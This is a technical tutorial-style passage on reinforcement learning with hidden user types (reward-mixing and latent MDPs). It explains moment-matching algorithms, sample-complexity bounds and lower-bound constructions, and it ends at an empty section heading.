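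In a two-step episode, the learner can ignore the difference between the two versions, because averages and pairwise products determine the probability of every record with two rewards. With three or more steps, the two versions can have different best policies. Kwon and colleagues suggest computing the best policy for each version, trying both on real episodes and keeping the one that earns more reward. This works only if there are few versions, but the choices may fall into several groups whose relative signs the data do not determine, and each extra group doubles the number of versions. For that case, they propose using products of three rewards, which differ between the versions. If the learner doesn't know w either, it can repeat the calculation for a grid of values between 0 and 1 and test the resulting policies. They only sketch these extensions and do not work out their exact complexity.

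### How the 2021 algorithm works

The rank-one calculation assumes exact averages and products, but a real learner has only estimates. Since the product of two rewards is 0 or 1, its standard deviation is at most 0.5. After 2,500 episodes that contain both choices, the standard error of μ is therefore at most 0.01. The learner also has to produce these episodes itself, which may take a particular series of actions.

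Standard exploration methods aim to visit single choices often enough. To use them for pairs, Kwon and colleagues define an augmented process, which adds a small memory to the original decision process. At each step, the learner picks an action and decides whether to mark the current choice. The memory holds up to two marked choices. For example, the assistant might mark a long answer in the first turn and a worked example in the third. At the end of the episode, the algorithm multiplies the rewards from the two marked choices and adds the result to a running average for that pair. Marking does not affect the user or what happens next.

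An episode with ten steps contains 45 pairs of steps, but the algorithm records only one pair per episode. This simplifies the proof, and a practical version could probably use more pairs per episode.

The algorithm gives each pair of choices an uncertainty score of about √(ι/n), capped at 1, where n is the number of times it has recorded the pair and ι is a logarithmic factor. It treats this score as an imaginary reward for completing the pair, and adds a similar bonus for choices whose effects on the state it has seldom observed. It then plans its choices to collect as much of this imaginary reward as possible, which leads it to explore where it is most uncertain. This is called reward-free exploration.

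After each episode the algorithm updates the scores and makes a new plan, and it stops when the best plan's value is below a set threshold. If no policy can complete a pair in more than one episode in a thousand, that pair adds at most 0.001 to a plan's value, so the algorithm doesn't use many episodes trying to complete it.

**Finding the sizes.** Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

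log|p₋(x)| + log|p₋(y)| = log|p₋(x)p₋(y)|.

The unknowns are now the logarithms of the half-differences, one for each choice. Each product gives a linear condition on two of them, so a linear program, which minimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints, can find them. Because the products are uncertain, the algorithm uses ranges instead of exact equations. If the product for long and short answers lies between −0.14 and −0.10, the sizes of the two half-differences must have a product between 0.10 and 0.14. If the range for a product includes zero, the program imposes only an upper limit on the product's size. It also keeps each half-difference small enough that the types' probabilities stay between 0 and 1, up to estimation error.

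Many solutions may satisfy these constraints. The program picks the one with the smallest sum of logarithms, which pushes half-differences toward zero wherever the data allow. In effect, the algorithm treats the types as agreeing about a choice unless the data indicate that they disagree.

If the range for a product excludes zero, the product's sign shows whether its two half-differences have the same sign or opposite signs. In the example, long answers and worked examples must have the same sign, and short answers must have the opposite sign to both. Each pair gives a condition on two yes-or-no unknowns, so finding the signs is a 2-satisfiability problem. Fast algorithms exist for such problems, although the version with three unknowns per condition is hard in general.

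Adding the half-differences to the average rewards gives an estimated reward function for one type, and subtracting them gives one for the other. A standard planner for partially observable problems then computes a history-dependent policy for the estimated model. This is tractable with two types because the learner's belief about the type is a single probability. The whole algorithm runs in time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, the episode length and 1/ε, where ε is the allowed shortfall from V*.

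For rewards with more than two possible values, Kwon and colleagues suggest replacing each product with a small table of joint probabilities, which requires somewhat more data and computation.

### Choices that never share an episode

In an ordinary MDP, a learner can ignore a state it cannot reach, since no policy will use it. But in a reward-mixing MDP, two choices that are each easy to reach may never occur in the same episode, so the learner cannot observe the product of their rewards.

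Suppose the assistant always has the option of opening with a long answer. The user then asks either a coding question, to which the assistant may give a short answer, or a writing question, to which it may give a worked example. An episode ends after the second answer. The learner can measure the products −0.12 (long, short) and 0.06 (long, example), but it can never measure the product for short answers and examples. At least three sets of half-differences fit:

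| | Long | Short | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Alternative | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.15 |
| Another alternative | 0.24 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

These three rows describe different preferences. Type 1 likes long answers with probability 0.8 in the first row, 0.9 in the second and 0.74 in the third, and no amount of data would settle which is right. But in every row, a short answer to a coding question succeeds with probability (0.5 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.74 after a long answer fails, and 0.13 / 0.5 = 0.26 after a long answer succeeds. The same holds for worked examples, so all three rows lead to the same policy.

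Kwon and colleagues prove that this works in general. They compare trajectory distributions, the probabilities of all sequences of states, actions and rewards under a given policy. If the true and estimated models give nearly the same trajectory distribution for every policy, they also give every policy nearly the same value, so the best policy for the estimated model is nearly the best for the true one.

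To show that the distributions are close, the proof sorts episodes by the choices they contain. The exploration phase ensures that no policy often produces episodes with a pair the learner has seldom recorded, because otherwise a plan to visit them would still have collected a lot of imaginary reward. In the remaining episodes, the learner has good estimates for every pair. If the types clearly differ on three or more choices, the three-choice formula applies and the estimated rewards are close to the true ones. If they clearly differ on at most two, the individual half-differences may be wrong, but only their product affects the probability of the episode, and the linear program has matched that product.

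### How many episodes it takes

The cost depends partly on the separation δ, which is the smallest nonzero half-difference between the types (0.2 in the first table). The main theorem of the 2021 paper says that, with high probability, the algorithm finds a policy within about ε of V* after at most

K = C × H⁶ × (S²A / ε²) × (H + A) × 1 / max(δ, ε/H²)²

episodes, times some logarithmic factors, where C is a constant. If δ is well above ε/H², the bound grows as 1/(ε²δ²), so halving the tolerated error quadruples the number of episodes. If δ is smaller than ε/H², it drops out of the formula and the bound grows as 1/ε⁴. Halving the error then takes sixteen times as many episodes.

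In the factor S²A(H + A), the S²AH term comes from learning how actions change the state. The S²A² term comes from measuring the products, since the S × A choices form (S × A)² ordered pairs.

Kwon and colleagues also show that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth. They construct a two-step problem with A actions in which every action succeeds half the time when averaged over the two types. One special action in the first step succeeds with probability ½ + √ε for type 1 and ½ − √ε for type 2. The second step has two special actions, one with the same probabilities and one with them reversed. The best policy plays the special first action, then picks one of the special second actions if it succeeded and the other if it failed. This earns 1 + 2ε in total, whereas a learner that misses the special action in either step earns 1.

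For ε = 0.01, the special actions succeed with probability 0.6 or 0.4, and the best policy earns 1.02. The learner has to find the special actions for both steps at once. If either action is wrong, the two rewards look like two fair coin tosses, and the learner can only rule out that combination. Even the right combination is hard to recognize, because both rewards are 1 with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. The learner therefore has about A² combinations to check, each taking on the order of 1/ε² episodes. Spreading the special actions over many states raises the bound to the order of S²A²/ε².

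In ordinary reinforcement learning, the number of episodes needed grows roughly in proportion to S × A, because the learner needs only one average reward for each choice of action in a state. With 20 states and 5 actions, it has 100 averages to estimate. A learner facing two hidden types also has to consider 4,950 pairs of different choices. If the number of choices grows tenfold, the ordinary learner needs about ten times as many episodes, while the learner facing two hidden types needs about a hundred times as many. In the two-step problem above, an ordinary learner would finish much sooner, but it would learn only that all actions have the same average reward, which gives it no reason to prefer any of them.

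Shared transitions do not reduce the number of episodes the learner needs. For general latent MDPs, the exponential lower bound of Kwon and colleagues is on the order of (SA)^M episodes, which is also (SA)² for two types. These are worst-case results, in which rewards for one choice give no hint about rewards for another. A chat assistant that can generalize from one question to similar ones may need far less data than the formula implies, although the theorem does not quantify the difference.

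### Why a good policy needs less data than the reward functions

The factor 1/ε⁴ in the 2021 bound comes from trying to recover the reward functions. If the types have a half-difference of 0.01 on every choice, the products of half-differences are 0.0001, up to sign, compared with 0 if the types agree about everything. Telling these two populations apart takes on the order of 1/0.0001², or 100 million, episodes. In general, a half-difference of ε gives products of size ε², and detecting them takes about 1/ε⁴ episodes. Kwon and colleagues note in the sequel that no method can do better with two types if the goal is to recover the model to accuracy ε.

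When the goal is only a good policy, the learner can stop much earlier. In a two-step problem where every choice has an average reward of ½, half-differences of 0.01 let an adaptive policy gain only about 0.0002 over one that ignores rewards, so a learner that misses them loses very little.

The sequel makes use of this by leaving the reward functions out of the proof. It shows directly that two models with similar averages and similar average products must have similar trajectory distributions for every policy. For two types, the general result requires a match for products of up to three rewards. When the types are equally common, however, the learner gets the third-order products for free. Writing μ(x, y, z) for the average product of three rewards from the same person,

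μ(x, y, z) = p₊(x)μ(y, z) + p₊(y)μ(x, z) + p₊(z)μ(x, y) − 2p₊(x)p₊(y)p₊(z).

In the chat example, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.27 + 0.5 × 0.41 + 0.7 × 0.13 − 2 × 0.175 = 0.081. The table of probabilities gives the same result: ½(0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.081. The formula holds because the two types are equally common, so they lie at equal distances on either side of the average and their third-order deviations cancel.

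The learner therefore still has to explore only pairs, and the bound on the number of episodes falls to the order of S²A²/ε², times logarithmic factors and a polynomial in the episode length and the number of reward values. The bound no longer depends on the separation δ, and reducing the tolerated error from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies it by about 100, compared with up to 10,000 before. It matches the lower bound in its dependence on S, A and ε, apart from logarithmic factors, so any further improvement for two equally common types would have to come mainly from reducing the dependence on episode length.

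The sequel's algorithm has to find a model that matches the measured averages and products, but the sequel leaves open how to do this efficiently for any number of types. With two equally common types and rewards of 0 or 1, the linear program and the sign step from 2021 appear to be enough, because they produce a model that matches these quantities to within a constant multiple of the measurement error.

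## How much more is needed when there are many types?

With M types, a learner may need products of up to 2M − 1 rewards from the same episode to find a near-optimal policy. Products of two rewards are enough for two equally common types, but they can fail if one type is more common. Statisticians call the average product of d rewards from one episode a moment of order d, so the averaged reward is a moment of order one and the average product of two rewards is a moment of order two.

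### Two populations that pairs cannot tell apart

Consider an action whose reward is 0 or 1. In world A, it succeeds with probability 0.3 for half of all people and 0.7 for the other half. In world B, it succeeds with probability 0.4 for 80% of people and 0.9 for the remaining 20%. Averaging the success rate, its square and its cube over people gives the first three moments:

| | World A | World B |
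|---|---|---|
| Order one | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Order two | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Order three | 0.185 | 0.197 |

Suppose an episode has three steps. The learner must take this uncertain action in the first two, and in the third it can take it again or choose a safe action that always pays 0.66. If the first two attempts succeed, the chance that a third would also succeed is the third moment divided by the second. That is 0.185 / 0.29 = 0.638 in world A and 0.197 / 0.29 = 0.679 in world B. The learner should therefore play safe in world A and take the uncertain action again in world B. (After any other start, the safe action is better in both.)

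A learner that measures only averages and pairs gets the same measurements in both worlds, so it will choose wrongly in one of them. The resulting loss is small here, about 0.02 in reward in the 29% of episodes that begin with two successes, or about 0.006 averaged over all episodes. Avoiding the mistake takes a lot of data, because the third moments differ by only 0.012 and the product of three rewards has a standard deviation of about 0.39. The learner needs about 10,000 episodes with three uncertain actions to reduce the standard error to a third of the difference.

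If the learner knew that the types were equally common, it could skip this measurement. The formula for two balanced types gives a third moment of 3 × 0.5 × 0.29 − 2 × 0.5³ = 0.185, which is right for world A but wrong for world B, where the types are not equally common.

### Why products of 2M − 1 rewards are enough

If p is a person's success rate, the polynomial (p − 0.3)(p − 0.7)(p − 0.4) is zero for everyone in world A. In world B it is zero for people with a rate of 0.4, but for the 20% with a rate of 0.9 it equals 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06, so its average is 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.012. Multiplying out the polynomial gives p³ plus terms with lower powers of p. Those lower powers have the same averages in both worlds, so the whole difference of 0.012 must come from the third moments.

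The same argument works for any two different populations with M types each. Together they have at most 2M success rates, and at least one of these rates has a different share in each population. Multiplying together a factor (x − r) for every other rate r gives a polynomial of degree at most 2M − 1 that is zero at all the rates except that one. Its average therefore differs between the populations, so they must differ in some moment of order 2M − 1 or lower.

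A lower order is not enough in general. The following two populations have three types each, and the table gives the share of people with each success rate:

| Success rate | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population C | 1/16 | – | 10/16 | – | 5/16 | – |
| Population D | – | 5/16 | – | 10/16 | – | 1/16 |

Populations C and D have the same first four moments (0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.144), but the fifth is 0.1088 in C and 0.1112 in D. By the same standard as before, telling the populations apart would take about 150,000 episodes. Chen and Moitra (2018), in *Beyond the Low-Degree Algorithm*, describe the general construction, which divides a set of success rates between two populations and chooses the weights so that all the lower moments agree.

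Most episodes contain several different choices (actions taken in particular states) rather than one action repeated. For a fixed list of choices, the rewards follow a mixture of product distributions, which means that a type is drawn at random and the rewards are independent given that type. Answers to a yes-or-no questionnaire follow the same kind of distribution, with questions in place of choices.

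The rule of 2M − 1 still holds, by an argument that Chen and Moitra also use. The true model and an estimated model have M types each, so we can take any 2M different choices and assign one to each type. For each choice, we subtract the assigned type's success rate from a person's success rate, then multiply the 2M differences. The product is zero for every type, because each type makes its own factor zero, so its average is zero in both models. Expanding the product therefore gives the moment of order 2M as a combination of lower moments, and the combination is the same for both models. If the two models have the same moments up to order 2M − 1, they also have the same moments of order 2M, then 2M + 1, and so on. They therefore give the same probability to every record of rewards, however long the episode is.

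### Estimating and matching moments

Kwon and colleagues turned this rule into an algorithm in 2022. They call it EM², for "estimate and match moments". Let d be 2M − 1 or the episode length H, whichever is smaller. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Explore until there are good enough estimates of the moments up to order d.
2. Find a reward-mixing MDP with M types whose moments match the estimates.
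3. Compute the best history-dependent policy for that model and return it.

The exploration step is the same as for pairs, except that the memory now holds up to d marked choices.

A simpler method would take each group of choices in turn and run the policy most likely to complete it. This could require on the order of (SA)²ᵈ episodes, because the learner would use many of them on groups that are hard to reach. The imaginary reward for completing seldom-recorded groups reduces this to about (SA)ᵈ. With it, the learner samples each group roughly in proportion to the highest probability with which any policy can complete it, so the estimates are most precise where they affect the policy most.

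The matching step allows for this uneven precision. If the learner has recorded a group n times, the model's moment may differ from the estimate by up to about √(ι/n), where ι is again a logarithmic factor. The learner can use any model that stays within this tolerance for every group.

### Why matching moments works for every policy

As with pairs, the proof shows that the true and estimated models give similar trajectory distributions under every history-dependent policy. Suppose two models have the same transitions, and their moments up to order d differ by at most δ on every group of choices that can occur. Then under any policy, the absolute differences between their trajectory probabilities sum to at most (4HZ)ᵈ δ, where Z is the number of possible reward values. The policy's values in the two models differ by at most H times this bound.

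The proof uses induction, an idea the paper credits to Chen and Moitra. It begins with the first reward of the episode and finds the smallest probability that any type in either model assigns to it. Every type's probability for this reward is then the smallest probability plus a remainder, and the proof handles these two parts separately:

- The smallest probability is the same for all types, so this part carries no information about the type. What is left to compare is the same two models in an episode with one step fewer.
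- The remainder differs between types and changes their weights. The type with the smallest probability has a remainder of zero, so it drops out. What is left to compare is two models with one type fewer between them, again in a shorter episode.

Suppose the first attempt succeeds in both worlds A and B. Subtracting the smallest success rate, 0.3, leaves remainders of 0 and 0.4 in world A, and 0.1 and 0.6 in world B. We then multiply each type's weight by its remainder. In world A, only the 0.7 type remains, with weight 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. In world B, the 0.4 type has weight 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the 0.9 type has weight 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which also total 0.2. These are 40% and 60% of the total, so the average success rate in world B is now 0.7, the same as in world A. The total weights match because the original averages did, and the new averages match because the original second moments did,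 so removing a type leaves the worlds matching in one fewer moment.

If the second attempt also succeeds, the smallest rate is 0.4, and world B loses its 0.4 type. Each world now has one type, but the success rates are 0.7 and 0.9. If the third moments had agreed, these rates would have been equal, leaving no difference between the worlds. In general, two models with M types each have 2M types in total. Leaving one type in each model takes 2M − 2 removals, and making those two types equal takes one further order of agreement, again for a total of 2M − 1.

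This argument still holds when the moments have small errors. If the remaining types have a total weight of p, a difference of δ in the original moments can become a difference of 3δ/p in the new ones. This can be large when p is small, but the remaining types contribute to the trajectory probabilities only in proportion to p, so the two effects cancel. Estimates of the reward functions themselves would still have the large error.

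The calculation depends on the policy only through the probability that it takes a given action after a given history. This probability is the same in both models, so the proof holds for any policy the learner uses.

To handle groups of choices that the learner has rarely recorded, the proof again sorts episodes into levels by their least-explored group. From one level to the next, the number of samples falls by a factor of four, so the error in the moments doubles. But the exploration step ensures that the highest probability of producing an episode at that level halves. Every level therefore adds about the same amount to the total error, and the number of levels grows only logarithmically.

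### A good policy without knowing the types

This proof doesn't recover the types, and sometimes no method could. Every record of up to four rewards has the same probability in population C as in population D. If an episode has four steps and the rewards from the other available actions don't depend on type, any policy has the same expected reward in C as in D. A learner that concludes the population is C when it is D therefore loses no expected reward. But its model would include a type that is never satisfied, making up one person in sixteen, when in reality one person in sixteen is always satisfied.

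*Tractable Optimality in Episodic Latent MABs* shows that in a bandit with M types, the learner can estimate the types' reward probabilities and weights if each episode lasts at least 2M − 1 steps. If the episode length H is shorter than that, the learner may be unable to estimate them, but a model that matches the moments of order H still gives a near-optimal policy for H steps.

The types in the estimated model may not exist. Suppose people's success rates for an action are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many types. The first three moments are then 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Two equally common types with success rates of about 0.21 and 0.79 have the same three moments. If this is the only uncertain action and there are three steps, a learner could plan perfectly with the two-type model, but a developer would be wrong to treat the two types as real groups of users.

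The difference between populations C and D matters to anyone who cares about more than average reward. The uncertain action never satisfies the worst-off type in C, but it satisfies the worst-off type in D 20% of the time. Someone designing a rule to protect the worst-off type would need to know which population they face, and four-step episodes cannot distinguish the two.

Even when the types are identifiable, the extra data needed to recover them can grow quickly with the number of types, M. In the bound from *Tractable Optimality in Episodic Latent MABs*, an error of δ in the moments can lead to an error on the order of δ to the power 1/(2M − 1) in the types' reward probabilities. With three types, ignoring constants, an error of 0.00001 in the moments could mean an error of about 0.1 in the reward probabilities. Measuring a moment that precisely could take up to 2.5 billion episodes.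 The error in the trajectory probabilities, by contrast, is proportional to δ.

### How many episodes the learner needs

The main theorem of Kwon and colleagues is that, with high probability, the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the optimum V* after at most about

K = C × (SA)ᵈ / ε² × poly(d, H, Z)ᵈ, with d = min(2M − 1, H),

episodes, up to logarithmic factors. Here poly stands for some polynomial and C is a constant. The dependence on ε is the same as for two equally common types. For 20 states and 5 actions, the factor (SA)ᵈ has these values:

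| Number of types | Long episodes | Three-step episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 2, equally common | 10⁴ | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |
| 3 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 10¹⁸ | 10⁶ |

For long episodes, the bound soon becomes useless as the number of types grows. In short episodes, the exponent never exceeds H, because a policy can't react to a correlation among more rewards than an episode contains. In conversations as short as those in WildChat, with one reward per turn, the exponent would typically be at most about three, however many types of user there are.

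The exponent also falls if reward probabilities can take only a few values. Kwon and colleagues show that if these probabilities are all multiples of 1/P for some whole number P, moments up to an order of about 2P log M are enough. This is because many types must share the same probability for a given choice, so one factor of the polynomial can be zero for all of them. For example, two models might have eight types each, with each type's reward for a given choice always 1 or always 0. For any choice, at least half of the 16 types have the same reward, so the first factor can eliminate eight types, the next at least half of the rest, and so on. Five factors eliminate all 16, so moments up to order four are enough, whereas the general rule would require order 15.

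This helps only if P is small. If probabilities are in steps of 0.1, P is 10, and 20 log M is less than 2M − 1 only when there are dozens of types. The bound still contains a factor of M to a power that grows with M, although this factor does not depend on the number of states or actions.

### A hidden sequence of actions

Some growth of the exponent with M is unavoidable. Consider a three-step episode with a different state at each step and 50 actions in each state. One action in each state is special, and every other action is a fair coin toss for everyone. There are four equally common types, whose rewards for the special actions are:

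| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Type 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each special action succeeds for half of all people, and any two of them both succeed for a quarter, as with coin tosses. But the third special action succeeds exactly when the first two have the same result. A learner that knows which actions are special can play the first two, then the third if their results match or any other action if they don't. This earns 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.75 on average, compared with 1.5 for a learner that ignores rewards.

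To discover this, the learner has to play all three special actions in one episode. As in the two-step problem for two types, a single wrong action makes the rewards look like independent coin tosses, so there are 50³ = 125,000 sequences to search. The learner can't tell from averages or pairs of rewards which actions are special, or even that any are.

If the pattern in the table is extended to longer episodes, each extra step doubles the number of types, so hiding a sequence of ten actions takes 512 types. Chen and Moitra found success rates for which the number of types grows only with the square of the number of steps, so 100 types can hide ten actions. Kwon and colleagues used this construction to prove that some reward-mixing MDPs require at least

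(SA)^Ω(√M) / ε²

episodes, where Ω(√M) means at least a constant times √M. The proof requires ε to be extremely small, below M^(−C√M) for some constant C, because the link between the hidden actions is very weak. It does not rule out much cheaper algorithms for a learner that accepts a larger shortfall.

Kwon and colleagues leave open the wide gap between this bound and the exponent of 2M − 1. Chen and Moitra also do not know the length of the longest sequence that M types can hide in this way, only that it is at most M. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* extends the approach to types that also change the dynamics, again with groups of up to 2M − 1 choices, but it does not narrow the gap for reward mixing.

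The problem is hard because the learner sees only the rewards of the actions it takes. If it could see the reward for every action in every state, it could identify the special actions from the data whether or not it had played them. Kwon and colleagues point out that the number of episodes needed would then grow only polynomially with M.

The sequence also stays hidden only because each state comes up once per episode. In a bandit problem, the learner could play a special action twice and notice that both rewards are always the same. *Tractable Optimality in Episodic Latent MABs* gives a bound that grows polynomially with the number of actions, and the part that grows exponentially with M or H does not depend on that number. With M types, each action has M success rates, one per type, so the rates for most actions are weighted combinations of the rates for a few others. The paper's algorithm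 relies on this relationship.

The algorithm first measures pairwise products for random actions and uses them to find a small core set of informative actions. It measures the higher moments only for the core set and calculates the rest. With three types and 1,000 actions, the core set needs at most about 17 combinations of an action and a reward value. That leaves about 1.4 million groups of five to measure, compared with 10¹⁵ for all actions. But the first stage also requires many measurements, since its bound grows with the fourth power of the number of actions.

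### The unsolved computational problem

All these bounds count episodes, not computing time. After exploring, EM² still has to find a matching model, and Kwon and colleagues note that trying all candidates may take time exponential in S × A. The linear program for two equally common types avoids such a search, but it is unclear how to extend the program to three or more types.

Computer scientists have studied a simpler problem, learning mixtures of product distributions, since the 1990s. In this problem, a learner sees n yes-or-no answers from each of many people and has to model a population with k types. Freund and Mansour solved the case of two types in 1999. Feldman, O'Donnell and Servedio later gave an algorithm for any fixed k, with a running time of n to a power on the order of k³. Chen and Moitra reduced the power to the order of k². Both algorithms find a model that predicts the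 answers well, but its types need not be the real ones. EM² is likewise meant to find a model that predicts well, but from trajectories instead of answers.

*Learning Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions using Spectral Decompositions* (Jain and Oh, 2013) gives a method whose running time is also polynomial in the number of types. It arranges the moments in a multi-dimensional table, called a tensor, and splits the tensor into one component per type. As with pairs, the data do not directly provide the entries in which the same question occurs more than once, so the method has to work around their absence. Tensor methods tend to require that no type's probabilities are a weighted combination of the other types'. They may fail, for instance, if one type's tastes lie exactly halfway between those of two others.

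More recent work also recovers the types themselves. *Source Identification for Mixtures of Product Distributions* (Gordon, Mazaheri and colleagues, 2020) gave the first explicit bound on the computation this takes, 2^O(k²) × n^O(k) operations. *Identification of Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions* (2023) reduces both the number of samples and the running time to about (1/ζ)^O(k), given 2k − 1 questions on which the probabilities of any two types differ by at least ζ. No method can work with fewer such questions in general. If the learner does not know which questions these are, searching for them adds a factor of n^O(k).

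With fewer questions of this kind, recovery may still be possible for most populations. *Causal Discovery in Mixtures of Populations* (2023) summarizes the results on generic identifiability, which allows for rare exceptions. But recovering a population close to one of the exceptions would still require a very large sample.

These algorithms do not carry over directly to reward-mixing MDPs. They use data in which everyone answers the same questions, whereas a learner in an MDP sees only the choices that came up in each episode and can estimate some moments much more precisely than others. Kwon and colleagues expect this to make the matching problem much harder, and it appears to remain open for three or more types.

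For practical use, *Tractable Optimality in Episodic Latent MABs* replaces moment matching with maximum likelihood, which looks for the model that makes the observed rewards most probable. It searches for this model with expectation–maximization (unrelated to EM² despite the name), a standard procedure that alternates between estimating how likely each person is to belong to each type and updating the types to fit those estimates. The procedure usually works, but it comes with no guarantee and can get stuck at a model that is not the best one.

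The paper tested this method on randomly generated bandit problems, including one with four types, 20 actions and 50,000 episodes of exploration, and one with seven types, 50 actions and 100,000 episodes. The method did better than the existing methods and needed far less data than the worst-case bound requires. With four types, the other methods that modeled the types also improved with more data, but a standard bandit algorithm that tracked only average rewards did not.

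## Does it help if types behave differently or the interaction is long?

Long interactions help when each exchange gives some evidence of the person's type, because the learner can then infer the type. Most conversations with chat assistants are too short for this. Differences in behavior between types can add evidence, but in the worst case they add none.

People who want different things often act differently. For example, after a bad answer, one user might leave while another rephrases the question. A latent MDP, the wider class that includes reward-mixing MDPs, allows for this by giving each type m its own transition probabilities Tₘ(s′ | s, a) and starting states, as well as its own reward function Rₘ. Tₘ(s′ | s, a) then no longer cancels from the belief update, so the next state can be evidence about the type even when the reward is not.

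### Behavior that gives nothing away

Kwon and colleagues proved in 2021 that this extra evidence can be useless. A small version of their construction has three equally common types of user, three steps and 50 actions at each step, only one of which is right. Users stay or leave as follows:

| | Step 1, right action | Step 1, wrong action | Step 2, right action | Step 2, wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
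| Type 1 | stays | leaves | stays | leaves |
| Type 2 | leaves | stays | stays | leaves |
| Type 3 | stays | stays | leaves | stays |

At step 3, the right action earns a reward of 1 if the remaining user is of type 1. Nothing else earns a reward.

Whatever the assistant does, a third of users leave at step 1 and half of the rest leave at step 2. The learner therefore can't tell from the departures which actions are right, and has to search through 125,000 sequences, as it did for the hidden sequence with shared transitions. Even the right sequence earns a reward with only one user in three. With M types, this construction gives the exponential lower bound mentioned earlier, which is on the order of (SA/M)^M / ε² episodes.

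### Sorting people by type

The users above are hard to tell apart because some types react identically at some steps. Kwon and colleagues rule this out with a condition called strong separation. For every action in every state, the absolute differences between any two types' probabilities for each combination of next state and reward must add up to at least δ. Differences in rewards alone can satisfy this condition. In the earlier chat example, the types differ least on worked examples, which satisfy 90% of one type and 50% of the other, so δ = |0.9 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.5| = 0.8.

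Suppose two types are equally common and the learner already knows their reward probabilities. If one type likes an action 80% of the time and the other 20%, a guess based on the majority of three rewards is right 90% of the time, and 13 rewards raise this to 99%. If the figures are 60% and 40%, a guess from three rewards is right only 65% of the time, and reaching 99% takes about 130 rewards. In general, the chance of a wrong guess after H steps is at most ½ exp(−Hδ²/8), so the number of steps needed grows as 1/δ².

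Data from other people does little to reveal a person's type when that person's own record is short. Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, simulated travelers on a grid of 80 cells, with different goals and different consistency in pursuing them. The learner saw only their routes. With ten steps per route, more routes improved the estimated reward functions but hardly improved the sorting of individual travelers, whereas longer routes improved both. Zhu and colleagues also prove that the distribution of routes with 2CS − 1 steps determines the whole population, where C is the number of combinations of goal and consistency and S is the number of cells. This simulation had four combinations, which gives 639 steps, although shorter routes may be enough.

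A learner usually has to learn the types while sorting people into them. The algorithm of Kwon and colleagues does both with expectation–maximization, updating a rough model of each type after every episode. Its guarantee requires episodes of at least about δ⁻⁴ steps, times logarithmic factors, and a starting model whose error is at most about δ². Earlier multi-task methods worked even if the types differed at only some choices, but they needed on the order of S²A/δ² steps. With 20 states, 5 actions and δ = 0.8, that is about 3,000 steps.

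The algorithm's success depends heavily on its starting model. In simulations with seven types and 30-step episodes, it did as well from a good start as it did with the true types, but from a random start it got stuck and found a worse policy. To find a good start, Kwon and colleagues propose learning to predict short stretches of interaction and then clustering the predictions. On a problem with three types and seven states, this took a million four-step episodes and 5,000 longer ones. The method failed when δ was below 0.2.

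*Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs* (Kausik, Tan and Tewari, 2022) instead sorts stored records by type. One choice where two types differ is enough to tell them apart, provided both types' records contain it often enough. The method estimates how often each next state follows a choice, using two well-separated parts of each record. To compare two records, it multiplies the differences between their estimates from one part by the differences from the other. This avoids squaring the noise, much as two separate rewards were needed to estimate μ(x, x). Ignoring logarithmic factors and problem-dependent constants, about M²S records are enough to sort every record correctly, if each is about M^(3/2) times as long as the process takes to forget where it started. In a grid world with two types, the method sorted 96.6% of records correctly, compared with 73.2% for expectation–maximization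 from a random start.

The method compares only transitions, though, so it could not tell the types apart in a reward-mixing MDP. Kausik and colleagues note that one could add rewards to the comparison if the types' rewards differ enough.

### How long is long enough?

Strong separation between types does not help if the episode is too short. In the earlier populations C and D, all six success rates are at least 0.2 apart, yet every four-step record is equally likely in both. We could therefore replace each type in the three-step example with a group of types whose extra signals have the same moments up to order three. Any two types would then differ at every step, but the signals would not help the learner find the right actions.

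*Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (2024) nearly settles how long each episode must be for a polynomial number of episodes to be enough. The threshold is about 1/δ² steps, times a logarithmic factor, and some problems with shorter episodes require more than a polynomial number. This threshold is close to the length at which a learner that knew the models could identify the person's type.

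Long episodes also make planning easier. Finding an exactly optimal policy for a latent MDP is PSPACE-hard in general, so an efficient method is very unlikely even if the learner knows every type's model. But with enough separation, the learner soon becomes confident about the type, and the rest of the episode is close to an ordinary MDP. The 2024 paper uses this to give a planning algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows slightly faster than any polynomial. A much faster algorithm would contradict the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture in computer science.

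A learner can always fall back on treating everyone as the same type. Kwon and colleagues point out that if rewards are never negative, some policy that ignores earlier rewards earns at least V*/M. This is because a learner that knew everyone's type would earn an average reward of at least V*, and one of the M types would contribute at least V*/M of it. Using that type's best policy for everyone therefore earns at least V*/M.

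Two papers from 2026 continue the work on planning with a fixed, hidden environment. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) studies how to compute the optimal value, exactly and approximately, when the learner may also be unable to see the current state. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) studies policies that do as well as possible in the worst environment. This is the planning problem for someone who wants to protect the worst-off type, and it doesn't depend on the types' weights.

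If the same person comes back for many episodes, the learner can carry over what it has learned. Mutti and Tamar (2024), in *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the learner knows all M possible tasks from earlier training and must find out which one it faces. If, for every pair of tasks, some choice distinguishes them, the total reward lost relative to a learner that knew the task from the start grows only as M² log n over n episodes. They also prove that under this assumption the loss must grow at least linearly with M.

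### Learning without telling the types apart

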